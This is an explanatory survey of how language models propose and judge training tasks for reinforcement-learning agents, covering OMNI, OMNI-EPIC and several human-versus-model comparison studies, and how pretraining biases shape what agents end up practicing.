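# Which training tasks language models propose, and the biases they inherit from pretraining

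## How a language model chooses an agent's training tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to high rewards. For decades, people wrote the exercises that agents practiced on. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose what an agent should practice, write the simulated world as code, and judge whether an exercise is worth the computing time. The models' proposals lean toward what was common in the human text they learned from and what later training encouraged. As a result, an agent may practice some skills a great deal and others hardly at all, without anyone having decided that it should.

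### Environments, tasks and rewards

An agent acts in an environment, which is the simulated or software world around it, including that world's rules and starting conditions. A task combines an environment with a goal and a rule for rewarding progress toward it, so the same environment can be used for different tasks. For example, on a flat field with a ball and a moving target, a robot practices shooting if it earns reward when the ball hits the target, but practices steering around obstacles if it loses reward whenever the ball touches the target.

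A task also needs a success checker, which is code or a model that decides whether the agent completed it. The checker is separate from the reward, which guides the agent's learning. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the task "run forward". The checker only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. The reward has to help the robot learn to run, so it gives credit for forward speed at every moment and for the rhythmic leg movements of a natural run. The agent never trains on the checker's result, which makes the checker harder to exploit.

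Many of today's agents are themselves language models, and their environments are software. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Their examples of environments include a code repository with a bug, where the agent succeeds once the tests pass, and a copy of Excel in which the agent must build a pivot table. They add that some people in the field use "environment" to mean a single task, while others use it to mean a collection of hundreds.

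### Why people stopped writing every task by hand

Cost is one reason to have a language model choose training tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly estimated that a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. The main obstacle was managing experts and checking their work, not finding them.

An agent learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, because all its attempts get the same score. Some developers discard a task once the agent solves it around 70% of the time. A fixed set of tasks therefore runs out as the agent improves, and the agent needs a steady supply of new ones at the right difficulty. The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued more generally in *AI-GAs* (2019) that nobody knows which environments would produce a generally capable agent, or in what order to present them, and that building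 them all by hand would be slow, expensive and limited by how well the designers understand each learner.

Automatic task generators existed before language models, but they produced only a narrow range of tasks. POET, a system that Clune worked on, described an obstacle course with a short list of numbers for the hilliness of the ground, the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps. It changed those numbers a little at a time and kept the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy. It could generate endless obstacle courses, but not a door or a game of chess, because no number in the list represented one.

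Widening the space of tasks creates a different problem because most learnable tasks are pointless. One common way to choose among tasks is by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *OMNI*, the forerunner of OMNI-EPIC, that an agent guided only by learning progress could rearrange silverware into slightly new patterns forever, improving each time. They added an interestingness judge, a language model prompted to assess whether a task is worthwhile and new (they call it a "model of interestingness").

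A language model can describe a door or a chess game in a sentence and write the code for it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats this as an established family of methods, in which a language model writes the reward, the environment or the sequence of lessons, and reinforcement learning uses the result to train a robot controller. One of these methods, Eurekaverse, generates progressively harder parkour courses, and the skills learned on them carry over to a real robot.

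A task generator is a language model that chooses an agent's training tasks, together with its prompt and the program around it. From predicting large amounts of text, the model learns a tendency to produce some tasks more readily than others, called the pretraining prior. Post-training is everything done to the model after that, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer, and it can shift this tendency.

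### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

OMNI-EPIC is convenient to follow because its prompts, settings and much of its generated code are public. It trains a simulated robot modeled on R2D2 that can roll forward or backward, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. Two language models from 2024, both long superseded, invent and judge the tasks.

The cycle starts from the task archive, which stores learned and failed tasks, each as a written description and code. The archive begins with three seed descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. The program picks one archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five learned and five failed. To measure similarity, it converts each task's text and code into a vector of numbers (an embedding) and compares the vectors' directions. Faldor and colleagues chose similar examples over contrasting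 ones so that each new task could build on the last.

The generator receives those examples with a prompt to propose one new task. The task must be something the robot can learn, and it must be interesting, which the prompt defines as novel, creative or surprising, or "useful according to humans". The prompt suggests real-world tasks and video games as inspiration, and excludes mazes and anything that requires grabbing or carrying. In one published run, the first numbered task was to cross a bridge with moving segments. The description specifies two platforms 20 meters apart, joined by five colored segments that each rise and fall by a meter every two seconds, slightly out of step with their neighbors.

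Next the model turns the task description into a Python program with four main functions. *Reset* puts the robot on the first platform and the segments in their starting positions. *Step* moves time forward, applying the robot's action and shifting each segment. *Reward* gives the robot points for staying up and for getting closer to the far platform. *Terminated* ends the attempt when the robot falls. The model also writes the success checker. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times, after which the system drops the task.

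The agent trains on the code, which does not exactly match the written description. Each bridge segment is 3 meters long in the description but 3.4 meters in the code, which divides the 17 meters between the platforms by five. In a later bridge task from the same run, the description defines success as reaching the end platform, but the code that checks for success requires the robot to be within 25 centimeters of the platform's center.

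An interestingness judge then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive. It may accept the task for any one of several reasons, including that it is new, surprising, fun to watch, or useful to people. The judge runs after the generator partly because the generator is shown only a handful of archived tasks and may have repeated one of the others.

If the judge accepts the task, an agent trains on it for two million simulator steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. Faldor and colleagues train a separate agent for every task, starting each one from the agent that mastered the most similar earlier task. The result is a population of specialists. The paper gives no evidence on how well any of them handles other tasks, so OMNI-EPIC can show which tasks the agents practiced, but not what a single agent trained on all of them would be good at.

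Finally, the success checker checks whether the agent succeeded at the task. If it did, the task goes into the archive as learned. After a failure, the model revises the task, perhaps with a different reward or a simpler world, and the agent tries again. If that attempt also fails, the task goes into the archive as failed. These labels are somewhat noisy. When 50 people judged videos of the robots, they agreed with the checker 72.7% of the time.

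### From proposals to practice

A task reaches the agent only if it survives every one of these steps, and a simple product keeps track of that:

q(t) ∝ p(t | c) · b(t) · m(t)

The training share q(t) is the fraction of the agent's practice that goes to task t. The context c is everything the generator sees, including the prompt and retrieved examples, and p(t | c) is the chance that the model proposes t in that context. The factor b(t) is the chance that the model then writes working code and a checker for the task, and m(t) is the chance that the judge accepts the finished task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the training shares are the products of these three factors, rescaled to add up to one. For a kind of task, such as all tasks involving balls, the proposal share is the sum of p over its members, and the training share is the sum of q.

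The formula is for bookkeeping and does not come from the OMNI-EPIC paper, though Zhang and colleagues had already used a similar method. They gave each task a sampling weight based on learning progress, multiplied the weight by 0.001 if the judge labeled the task boring, and rescaled the weights to sum to one.

Modest preferences compound because the probabilities at each stage multiply. In an invented example, a generator proposes platform-crossing 20% of the time and bargaining with another agent 5% of the time. The code works for 90% of the platform-crossing tasks and 30% of the bargaining tasks, and the judge accepts 80% of both. The products are 0.144 and 0.012, so a fourfold gap in proposals becomes a twelvefold gap in the tasks that reach training, even though the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate.

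Published pictures of generated tasks can hide part of this. The best-known figure from OMNI-EPIC maps 200 rounds of task generation, run without training any agents, and leaves out tasks whose code did not run. It therefore shows only the tasks that remain after filtering by b, and a reader cannot recover p from it. In the run that produced the moving bridge, the judge rejected only one of 23 tasks, while the agents learned 16 and failed 6. Most of the selection in that run must have happened earlier, in which tasks the model proposed and which it could build.

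The formula also assumes that every accepted task gets the same amount of practice, which isn't true when failed tasks are retried. OMNI-EPIC's settings allow one revision after a failure. If the second attempt also runs for two million steps, a task the agent fails at first gets twice as much practice as one it learns on the first attempt. Hard tasks can then use more of the training budget than q(t) suggests, and the agent may still fail them.

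In addition, c changes from one cycle to the next. After the agents had learned a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the generator proposed a bridge with both, and an agent that started from the earlier moving-bridge skill learned it. After one agent failed to learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out pushing. When Faldor and colleagues hid the failed examples from the generator, it proposed similar unlearnable tasks again, and the agents learned only 7 tasks, compared with 16 in the main run.

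Starting from a similar, already trained agent probably strengthens this loop. In a comparison over 25 tasks, it raised the median success rate from 36.8% to 63.2%. Tasks similar to those already in the archive are therefore more likely to be added as successes and later used as examples. This is an inference from the method's design, as the experiment did not track which kinds of task became more common.

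The value of p also depends on the sampling temperature. The generator ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same context yields nearly the same task every time. Most of the variety in a run comes from the random choice of archived task at the start of each cycle. A task's share of a whole run is the formula's average over all the contexts that came up.

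Other systems weight the same steps differently. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional virtual worlds, the language model Gemini sets instructions that look achievable from the agent's current position and also scores the attempts. The model doesn't have to program the world, which already exists, so b measures only whether it can score the attempt. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) generates command-line tasks for language-model agents. People choose the domains, such as networking, security and games, the model invents a user's request within each, and a feasibility check discards unclear or unworkable tasks. The model's biases therefore mainly affect which tasks it proposes within each domain. *GLM-5* (2026) built more than 10,000 environments from real software issues and used a language model to help read the test results. The issues people reported largely replace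 p, but b still matters because some repositories are easier to set up and test automatically than others.

A reference distribution is the mix of tasks a generator is compared with, such as the tasks people set themselves or the tasks an agent will meet in use. A kind of task is overtrained if it gets more practice than it would under the reference distribution with the same training budget, and undertrained if it gets less. The same generator can therefore overtrain ball games relative to one reference distribution and undertrain them relative to another.

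### What code can express and what a model is likely to propose

Faldor and colleagues chose to represent environments as code because code can describe so many of them. Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform, so a generator that writes Python could in principle produce any environment a computer can simulate. In *AI-GAs*, Clune calls an encoding "Darwin Complete" if it can create any possible learning environment. The 2024 system is not Darwin Complete, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, mainly because it writes code for a single physics simulator.

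Even a fully Darwin complete generator could have a strong bias. Darwin completeness concerns which tasks the language can describe, but what the agent practices depends on how likely the generator is to propose each one. Two generators that can describe the same tasks may propose them with very different probabilities. Suppose a generator proposes a particular task once in 100,000 tries. The chance that the task appears in a run of 200 proposals is about 0.2%. If each proposal led to an hour of training, one machine would take more than eleven years, on average, to reach it.

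In 2019, Clune warned that an encoding able to generate any environment in theory might be too expressive to search in practice. He considered building in prior knowledge as one remedy, for example by keeping every environment inside a simulator with our laws of physics. The pretraining prior narrows the search in a similar way, by concentrating probability on tasks that resemble things people write about. This narrowing makes the search tractable but also introduces the bias, so removing the prior would remove the benefit too.

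Faldor and colleagues think a generator might move beyond the distribution of human data as its archive fills with new discoveries. In their long run, the system produced moving platforms, levers and buttons that the seed tasks lacked, and they could not find the same environments online. They do not rule out that the system produces environments similar to its training data, and they leave generalization beyond human data to future research. Their web search checked for copied environments, but it can't show whether the overall mix of tasks still follows what people tend to write about. That can happen even when each task, such as a soccer drill with a moving goalkeeper or a robot clearing tables in a busy restaurant, is new in every detail.

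## Using human judgments of what is interesting

A pretraining prior is useful because it gives a rough sense of which tasks are worth an agent's time. Zhang and colleagues built OMNI to use that sense, and they explain why anyone would want to use a language model's preferences to choose training tasks.

### The case for borrowed judgment

As the silverware example shows, learning progress measures whether an agent is getting better at a task, but not whether the improvement matters. Dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard doesn't remove the pointless ones, so choosing between, say, collecting a seventh piece of wood and building a furnace requires another rule.

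Researchers have tried for years to define what is interesting with a formula, for example by rewarding agents for behaving in new ways or for reaching situations they predict badly. Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas fall to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty can produce many trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Another standard example is television static, which an agent can never predict and learns nothing from.

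People can judge what is interesting without a formula. Children pick up skills in play that they use years later, and scientists follow odd results without knowing where they lead. Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of judgment to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". People also write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so a model that learns to predict their text should pick up some of the same distinctions. Researchers can then draw on this judgment by asking the model, even though nobody has managed to define it.

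Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind add a more formal reason in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its products keep surprising that observer, and if learning from earlier products helps the observer predict later ones. Static fails the second condition because seeing more of it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next. A series of chess lessons might meet both conditions for a beginner and neither for a grandmaster. On this view, anyone who builds a task generator has to choose whose surprise and learning count. Human observers are a reasonable choice if people will use the resulting agents.

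All this is a strong reason to filter tasks by something other than learning progress, and a decent reason to try human judgment first. But using a language model for that judgment also assumes that its answers match what people would say, and that what interests people is what an agent needs to practice. The second assumption could easily be wrong, since people presumably write more about scoring goals than about getting up after a fall, and a soccer robot needs to practice both.

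### How OMNI weighs tasks

OMNI starts from learning progress. At regular intervals the program tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck, so that a task that random actions solve 30% of the time starts from zero. It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate: a recent one, and a gradual one that lags behind it. Learning progress is the gap between them:

L = | f(s_recent) − f(s_gradual) |, where f(s) = 0.9s / (0.8s + 0.1)

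Here s is a success rate, and f stretches the low end of the scale. Since f(0) = 0, f(0.1) = 0.5 and f(1) = 1, a rise in success rate from 0 to 0.1 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. Because of the absolute value, the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

Next, the language model judges which tasks are interesting. The program starts a list of interesting tasks with the task that has the highest success rate. It shows the model this list as things the agent already does well and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring. It then adds the unlabeled task with the highest success rate to the list and asks again, until every task has a label. For example, once "collect wood" is on the list, the model labels "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, and "place table" might join the list next. Boring tasks keep one thousandth of their weight.

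So a task is listed as interesting if the model does not label it boring. Whatever the prompt's wording about interest, in practice the model filters out tasks that add little to those already listed, which is a narrower job than deciding what is worthwhile.

### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds, using GPT-3 as the judge in one and GPT-4 in the other two. The results matter as the first test of the idea, but they don't show what a current judge would do because both models are long out of date.

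Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which some items are prerequisites for others. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting coal or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the same actions a set number of times, and 1,023 placeholders for tasks far beyond the agent's ability, which the agent is assumed to fail.

BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with keys, balls, boxes and doors. It has four kinds of instruction (go to something, pick it up, open a door, put one thing next to another), and each task is a sequence of one to five of them. That gives 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364 tasks.

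AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. Here GPT-4 proposes three new tasks at a time, based on what the agent can and can't do, and writes the conditions for success.

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI in each world with an agent that practiced tasks chosen uniformly at random and with one that practiced tasks chosen by learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A task counts as learned if the agent's success rate on it is at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

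| World | Uniform sampling | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 (4–6) | 55 (54–56) | 82 (80–87) |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only | 3 (2–3) | 9 (9–11) | 14 (14–14) |
| BabyAI | 1 (0–1) | 4 (4–6) | 8 (7–10) |
| AI2-THOR | 0 (0–2) | 2 (0–3) | 13 (11–17) |

In Crafter, the uniform agent spent about 91% of its practice on the placeholders and about 1% on the 15 interesting tasks, so it had little chance to learn the interesting ones. Learning progress is a more meaningful baseline. It averaged 52% success on the interesting tasks, while OMNI averaged 78%.

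More surprisingly, the OMNI agent also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, even though the program had cut their weight a thousandfold. This is probably because an agent that collects wood reliably already has most of what it needs to collect three pieces. The agent spent the time it saved on repeats learning new skills, and needed little extra practice to learn the repeats. This is good evidence that practicing near-duplicates wastes time. It is weaker evidence that the judge can tell a worthwhile skill from a pointless one, because every boring task in this test was a near-duplicate of an interesting one.

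The BabyAI result is in the same direction but small. Eight tasks is about 0.6% of the 1,364 in the set, and average success across all of them was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone.

AI2-THOR has the largest relative gap and is the hardest to interpret. The baselines drew their tasks from a random generator that could string together up to ten successive states of the kitchen. One example combines the unrelated chores of breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up a loaf. GPT-4's published suggestions are much simpler, such as slicing a potato, picking up a knife or finding the coffee machine. An agent will learn more tasks if they are easier, whether or not they are interesting. Because nobody can test an agent on infinitely many tasks, Zhang and colleagues also scored each method only on tasks that had already come up in sampling, so the 13 and the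 2 are not scores on the same set of tasks. The comparison does show that GPT-4 was much better than random generation at finding tasks within the agent's reach, which is useful in itself.

### Who decided what was boring

To check the language model's judgments, Zhang and colleagues replaced them with an oracle, labels they wrote by hand. In Crafter, they labeled the 15 chosen tasks as interesting and everything else as boring. In BabyAI, they labeled only the four single-instruction tasks as interesting. Agents trained with the language model's labels did almost as well as agents trained with the oracle's, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

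The researchers read this as evidence that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. It is at least evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4 agreed with these four researchers. But the Crafter and BabyAI prompts had already given the model much of the rule that the oracle applies. One of the three worked examples in the Crafter prompt lists "collect wood" as something the agent does well and then labels "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as not interesting. The examples in the BabyAI prompt explain that recombinations of known instructions are not interesting. Only the AI2-THOR prompt had no examples, and that experiment had no oracle.

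Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler judge on the main Crafter tasks and found no significant difference between it and GPT-3 over 30 million training steps. They converted each task description into an embedding, grouped similar embeddings into clusters, and treated a task as boring if its cluster already contained an interesting one. This method requires only a measure of how similar two descriptions are, with no judgment about what people enjoy.

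The language model did better than text embeddings once the researchers added 105 compound tasks, which join two of the interesting tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". Embeddings can rate a compound as more novel than "collect coal" because its wording is longer and less like "collect wood". GPT-3 more often treated a compound as adding little for an agent that could already do both halves. Agents using its labels learned 96 tasks, compared with 101 using the oracle and 67 using learning progress alone. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a language model contributes something beyond text similarity, though it still concerns only whether tasks are redundant.

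GPT-3 wrongly labeled tasks boring when the researchers added synonyms, which are tasks with the same goal under different names, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". Most people would also call these boring, but the agent received each task as a bag of words and knew no English, so it had to learn separately that "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing. The synonyms were new tasks for this agent, and the oracle in this experiment labeled them interesting. The agent learned 307 tasks with GPT-3's labels, hardly more than the 302 it learned using learning progress alone, and 389 with the oracle's labels. When the researchers told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent has no language knowledge, GPT-3 changed its labels and the agent learned 393 tasks.

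Zhang and colleagues stress that the fix was easy, and they report early signs that GPT-3 and GPT-4 can make the correction themselves when given the agent's success rates on the different wordings. But the error came directly from the human viewpoint that the method is designed to use. People find "gather wood" redundant because they know English. They also have hands, long memories and a sense of balance, and judgments that assume an agent has all of these could rule out practice that a robot needs. The researchers could measure the damage here because they had an oracle, which, as they point out, will often be infeasible to build in more complex worlds.

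The researchers also made their own judgment about what matters before any model was involved. They dropped the seven survival tasks from Crafter's original 22, along with the need to eat and fend off monsters. This was sensible, since an agent might know how to make a pickaxe and still fail because a monster killed it on the way. OMNI also came out ahead when they reran the comparison in the unmodified game, although with only three runs per method and less than a third of the training. But the main results never tested whether a judge would give survival skills appropriate weight relative to toolmaking. Agents trained on a task list that leaves out a kind of skill won't practice it, and measuring agreement with the oracle would not reveal the omission.

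### Measuring interest inside OMNI-EPIC

OMNI had a fixed list of tasks to check against, at least in Crafter and BabyAI. OMNI-EPIC invents its tasks as it runs, so Faldor and colleagues tested the value of interestingness with two controls. One deleted the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipped the judge. The other kept both but removed the task archive, so the generator had no access to earlier tasks.

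They compared the resulting collections in two ways. To measure diversity, they embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more cells than either control. This is the more persuasive of the two measures because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment of what is interesting. However, a task can raise the score by being different even if it isn't worth learning, and the result comes from three runs per method in which every task was assumed to be learnable. If the full system and a given control were equally good, all three of the full system's runs would still score above all three of the control's one time in 20 by chance.

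To measure progress, they extended an older metric called ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved). It counts a new environment if it is neither too easy nor too hard and the system eventually solves it. ANNECS-OMNI also requires the task to be interesting compared with those already solved, as judged by a language model. Over five runs with real training, the full system scored significantly higher than both controls, and its score was still rising when the runs ended.

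This evaluation is circular because the full system uses a language model to propose interesting tasks and to filter them, and then a language model counts how many are interesting. A preference that the models share, for example for moving platforms over balancing on uneven ground, would raise the score without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues had already predicted this kind of problem. They expect any model of interestingness to develop pathologies once a system is optimized against it, and they propose correcting the model with human feedback.

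The controls also leave the pretraining prior in place, because the same language model generates the tasks whether or not its prompt asks for interesting ones. The comparison therefore measures the value of asking for interesting tasks, not how much human text shapes the proposals. It also can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the judge, because the control drops both. I think the prompt has the larger effect, since the judge rejected only one of 23 tasks in the published run, but nobody has tested this.

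### Agreement with people on math problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked a wider group of people what interests them in math problems, which was not done for the oracle in OMNI or the score in OMNI-EPIC. They recruited 63 people with college math experience through a crowdsourcing site, surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and put the same questions to 12 language models.

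The crowdsourced participants rated problems from American high-school contests and handwritten variants that changed the size of the numbers or the number of steps. Each person thought about a problem for at least a minute, then scored how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the scores for each problem and calculated R², the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages account for. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 depending on the model, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the participants.

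By this measure, the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A model can exceed 0.72 because the comparison between halves uses smaller, noisier groups. This supports Zhang and colleagues' premise, but I would not rely on the exact figures, because there were only 18 problems, including a deliberately dull control ("What is 28 + 13?"), and the 95% interval on the human figure runs from 0.53 to 0.87.

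Averages also don't show how much people differ. Mishra and colleagues compared the spread of ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of points that ratings must shift to turn one set into another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the other 11 ranged from 15.6 to 21.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from the human ratings, although they are far stronger than Mistral 7B at solving math problems.

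This matters because a task generator normally relies on one judge. If half of people love a problem and half find it tedious, a group of human judges would accept it some of the time, but a single model that gives nearly the same score on every attempt will either always accept it or always reject it. Mishra and colleagues got closer to the spread of human judgments by pooling several models.

The models also differed from people on why a problem is interesting. The Olympiad competitors rated the importance of reasons such as a simple and elegant statement. For each reason, their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers per reason over 50 attempts.

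One of those differences, how closely interest follows difficulty, could affect training directly. The R² calculated for each participant averaged 0.47. It was 0.9 or higher for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and above 0.8 for most of the other models. Part of the gap may be noise, since one person's handful of ratings varies more than a model's repeated answers. But a gap this large suggests that reasoning models' ratings of how interesting a math problem is mostly reflect how hard they think it is.

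In a system like OMNI, learning progress is supposed to account for difficulty, and the judge is supposed to assess what else makes a task interesting. A judge that mainly tracks difficulty would add little, and could steer the agent away from easy skills that are useful in many tasks. This concern extrapolates from contest math to robot tasks and games, where nobody has published the same measurement.

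The most relevant result for task generators comes from a smaller follow-up. Mishra and colleagues had three models write contest problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked 30 new participants to rate how interesting the rest were, without saying where they came from. People found many of them interesting, with average scores around 60 for all three models. However, the models were poor at predicting these ratings. The best correlation was 0.34 (an R² of about 0.11) and was not statistically significant. A model's agreement with people on human-written problems also did not predict its agreement on model-written ones.

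A model writes nearly all the tasks that an interestingness judge scores. If the pattern holds beyond math, the reassuring figures of 0.48 to 0.78 apply to a kind of task the judge rarely scores. The researchers suspect that the difference lies in the problems themselves, since the embeddings of model-written problems formed separate clusters from those of human-written ones.

### Agreement with experts on research proposals

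Contest problems are short enough that people can get a feel for them in a minute. Judging whether a research project is worth months of work is harder, and closer to what an open-ended generator would eventually have to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all from cases where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The researchers' colleagues agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

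Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and none of them was clearly distinguishable from guessing, which on 92 pairs usually gives a score within ten points of 50%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, so models may have some of this ability, but its best score is still well below the researchers' 77%.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to biases that would also matter in a task generator. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. OMNI-EPIC's judge also works from a prompt that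 describes what to look for, so a similar bias might lead it to reward tasks for echoing the prompt's wording.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 could form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The time estimate fits the study's design, which allowed 90 minutes of solo reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The benchmark is also small, and it measures agreement with experts rather than the ability to pick projects that turn out well.

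Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers in the study who compared the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the text. In 23% they had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Agreement rose to around 80% only for confident judgments with a wide gap in scores. People share a sense of which proposals are clearly good or clearly bad, but for the many in between, a model that matches one expert will often disagree with another.

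## How model-proposed tasks differ from those people set themselves

A person and a model could give every math problem on a list the same score and still write very different lists when asked for their own ideas. For training an agent, differences in what they propose may matter more than differences in how they judge, because a judge can only choose among the tasks that a generator has proposed. Researchers have compared people and models directly in two settings. In one, both invented pastimes in an imaginary room, and in the other, both chose what to practice in a small game.

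### Inventing ways to pass the time

Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 176 people to imagine passing the time in a room with some ordinary items. Each person invented at least three tasks that used the items, and gave each task a title, a list of items, a setup, a goal and a way to keep score. Some people saw a list of 32 items, and others saw the same list without seven of the most entertaining ones, including dice and a basketball. The list also contained either a person or a mannequin, so the researchers could separate the effect of having company from the effect of having a human shape in the room.

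The researchers gave the same assignment to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model received only the assignment in one condition, and in the other it also received one participant's questionnaire results on personal values and thinking style, so that every participant had a model counterpart. The participants and the model in each condition each produced about a third of the 1,718 tasks. Software grouped the tasks by the similarity of their text, and the groups fell into three themes: physical activities and sports, relaxation and household activities, and mental and artistic activities.

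People divided their tasks fairly evenly among the themes, whereas 74% of the profile-matched model's tasks were mental or artistic, such as writing or playing music. The other large differences were in household activities and in tasks for more than one person.

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o, assignment only | GPT-4o, matched to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household | 32% | 3% | 5% |
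| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Multiplayer, with another person present | 58% | 29% | 24% |

Of the people who had company, 83% invented at least one social task, such as a pillow fight or a guessing game called "Guess Who I Am". People often invented tasks that used everyday objects such as clothes hangers, but the model almost never proposed such tasks.

Another 75 people rated the tasks from 0 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They rated the model's tasks as needing more thought and less physical effort than people's own. The model's tasks used the arms and legs less, but the hands, eyes and ears about as much. They were also rated more novel and more fun. The judge in a system like OMNI-EPIC can accept a task because it is new or fun to watch, so it probably wouldn't correct the shortage of chores among the model's tasks, and might make it worse.

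The ratings may favor the model, because the raters saw all 575 of the people's tasks but only the first task from each of the 176 profile-matched runs. If people's later ideas were weaker than their first ones, some of the model's advantage comes from this difference. The shares in the table don't have this problem, because they cover all the tasks.

Lu and colleagues tested a single model, now long superseded, on leisure activities, and did not train an agent on the results, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a task generator would propose. OMNI-EPIC, for example, prompts its model for tasks that a rolling, jumping robot can learn, so 74% of them are unlikely to involve poetry or music. Task generators might still propose too few routine and social tasks, but that is a guess until someone runs the same comparison with a generator's actual prompt.

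The size of the gap also depends on the reference distribution. A household robot presumably needs to spend more than 32% of its practice on household tasks, so a generator that proposed the same mix of tasks as GPT-4o would undertrain it on them by more than the gap in the table.

### Choosing what to practice

Open-ended questions can be interpreted in different ways, and GPT-4o may have taken "pass the time" as a request for a clever activity, while people said what they would do. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, avoided much of this problem by fixing the list of goals. They point out that systems such as OMNI-EPIC use language models as a proxy for human interest, although nobody had directly compared how models and people choose goals.

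In their game, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe, which is either two or four ingredients in a particular order. The recipe never changes, and after each attempt the player learns only whether it worked. The potions are assigned for 12 practice rounds, then the player chooses freely for 144 rounds. The game ends with a surprise test on every recipe, including those of two new potions, which a player could work out from the others. Without this test, a player who made the same potion 144 times would look very successful even if they couldn't make the others.

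The researchers already had results from 175 people, who played a visual version. They ran a text version 50 times with each of five models, including Centaur, which its developers trained on the results of psychology experiments. Newer models have since replaced the others. To measure how widely a player spread its choices, the researchers used goal entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the fraction of free rounds spent on potion i. Entropy ranges from 0, for a player who always picks the same potion, to ln 6 ≈ 1.79, for one who divides the rounds equally among all six. The table gives averages, and the test scores leave out the two new potions.

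| Player | Goal entropy | Repeated the previous potion | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Correct in free rounds | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 62% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 63% | 26% | 17% |

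People spread their choices about as widely as if they had divided the rounds equally among five potions. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and repeated it. In the free rounds it was right more than twice as often as people were, but on the test it was right only about a third as often as they were. Its median test score was 17%, or one potion in six, which is the score of a player who knows exactly one recipe.

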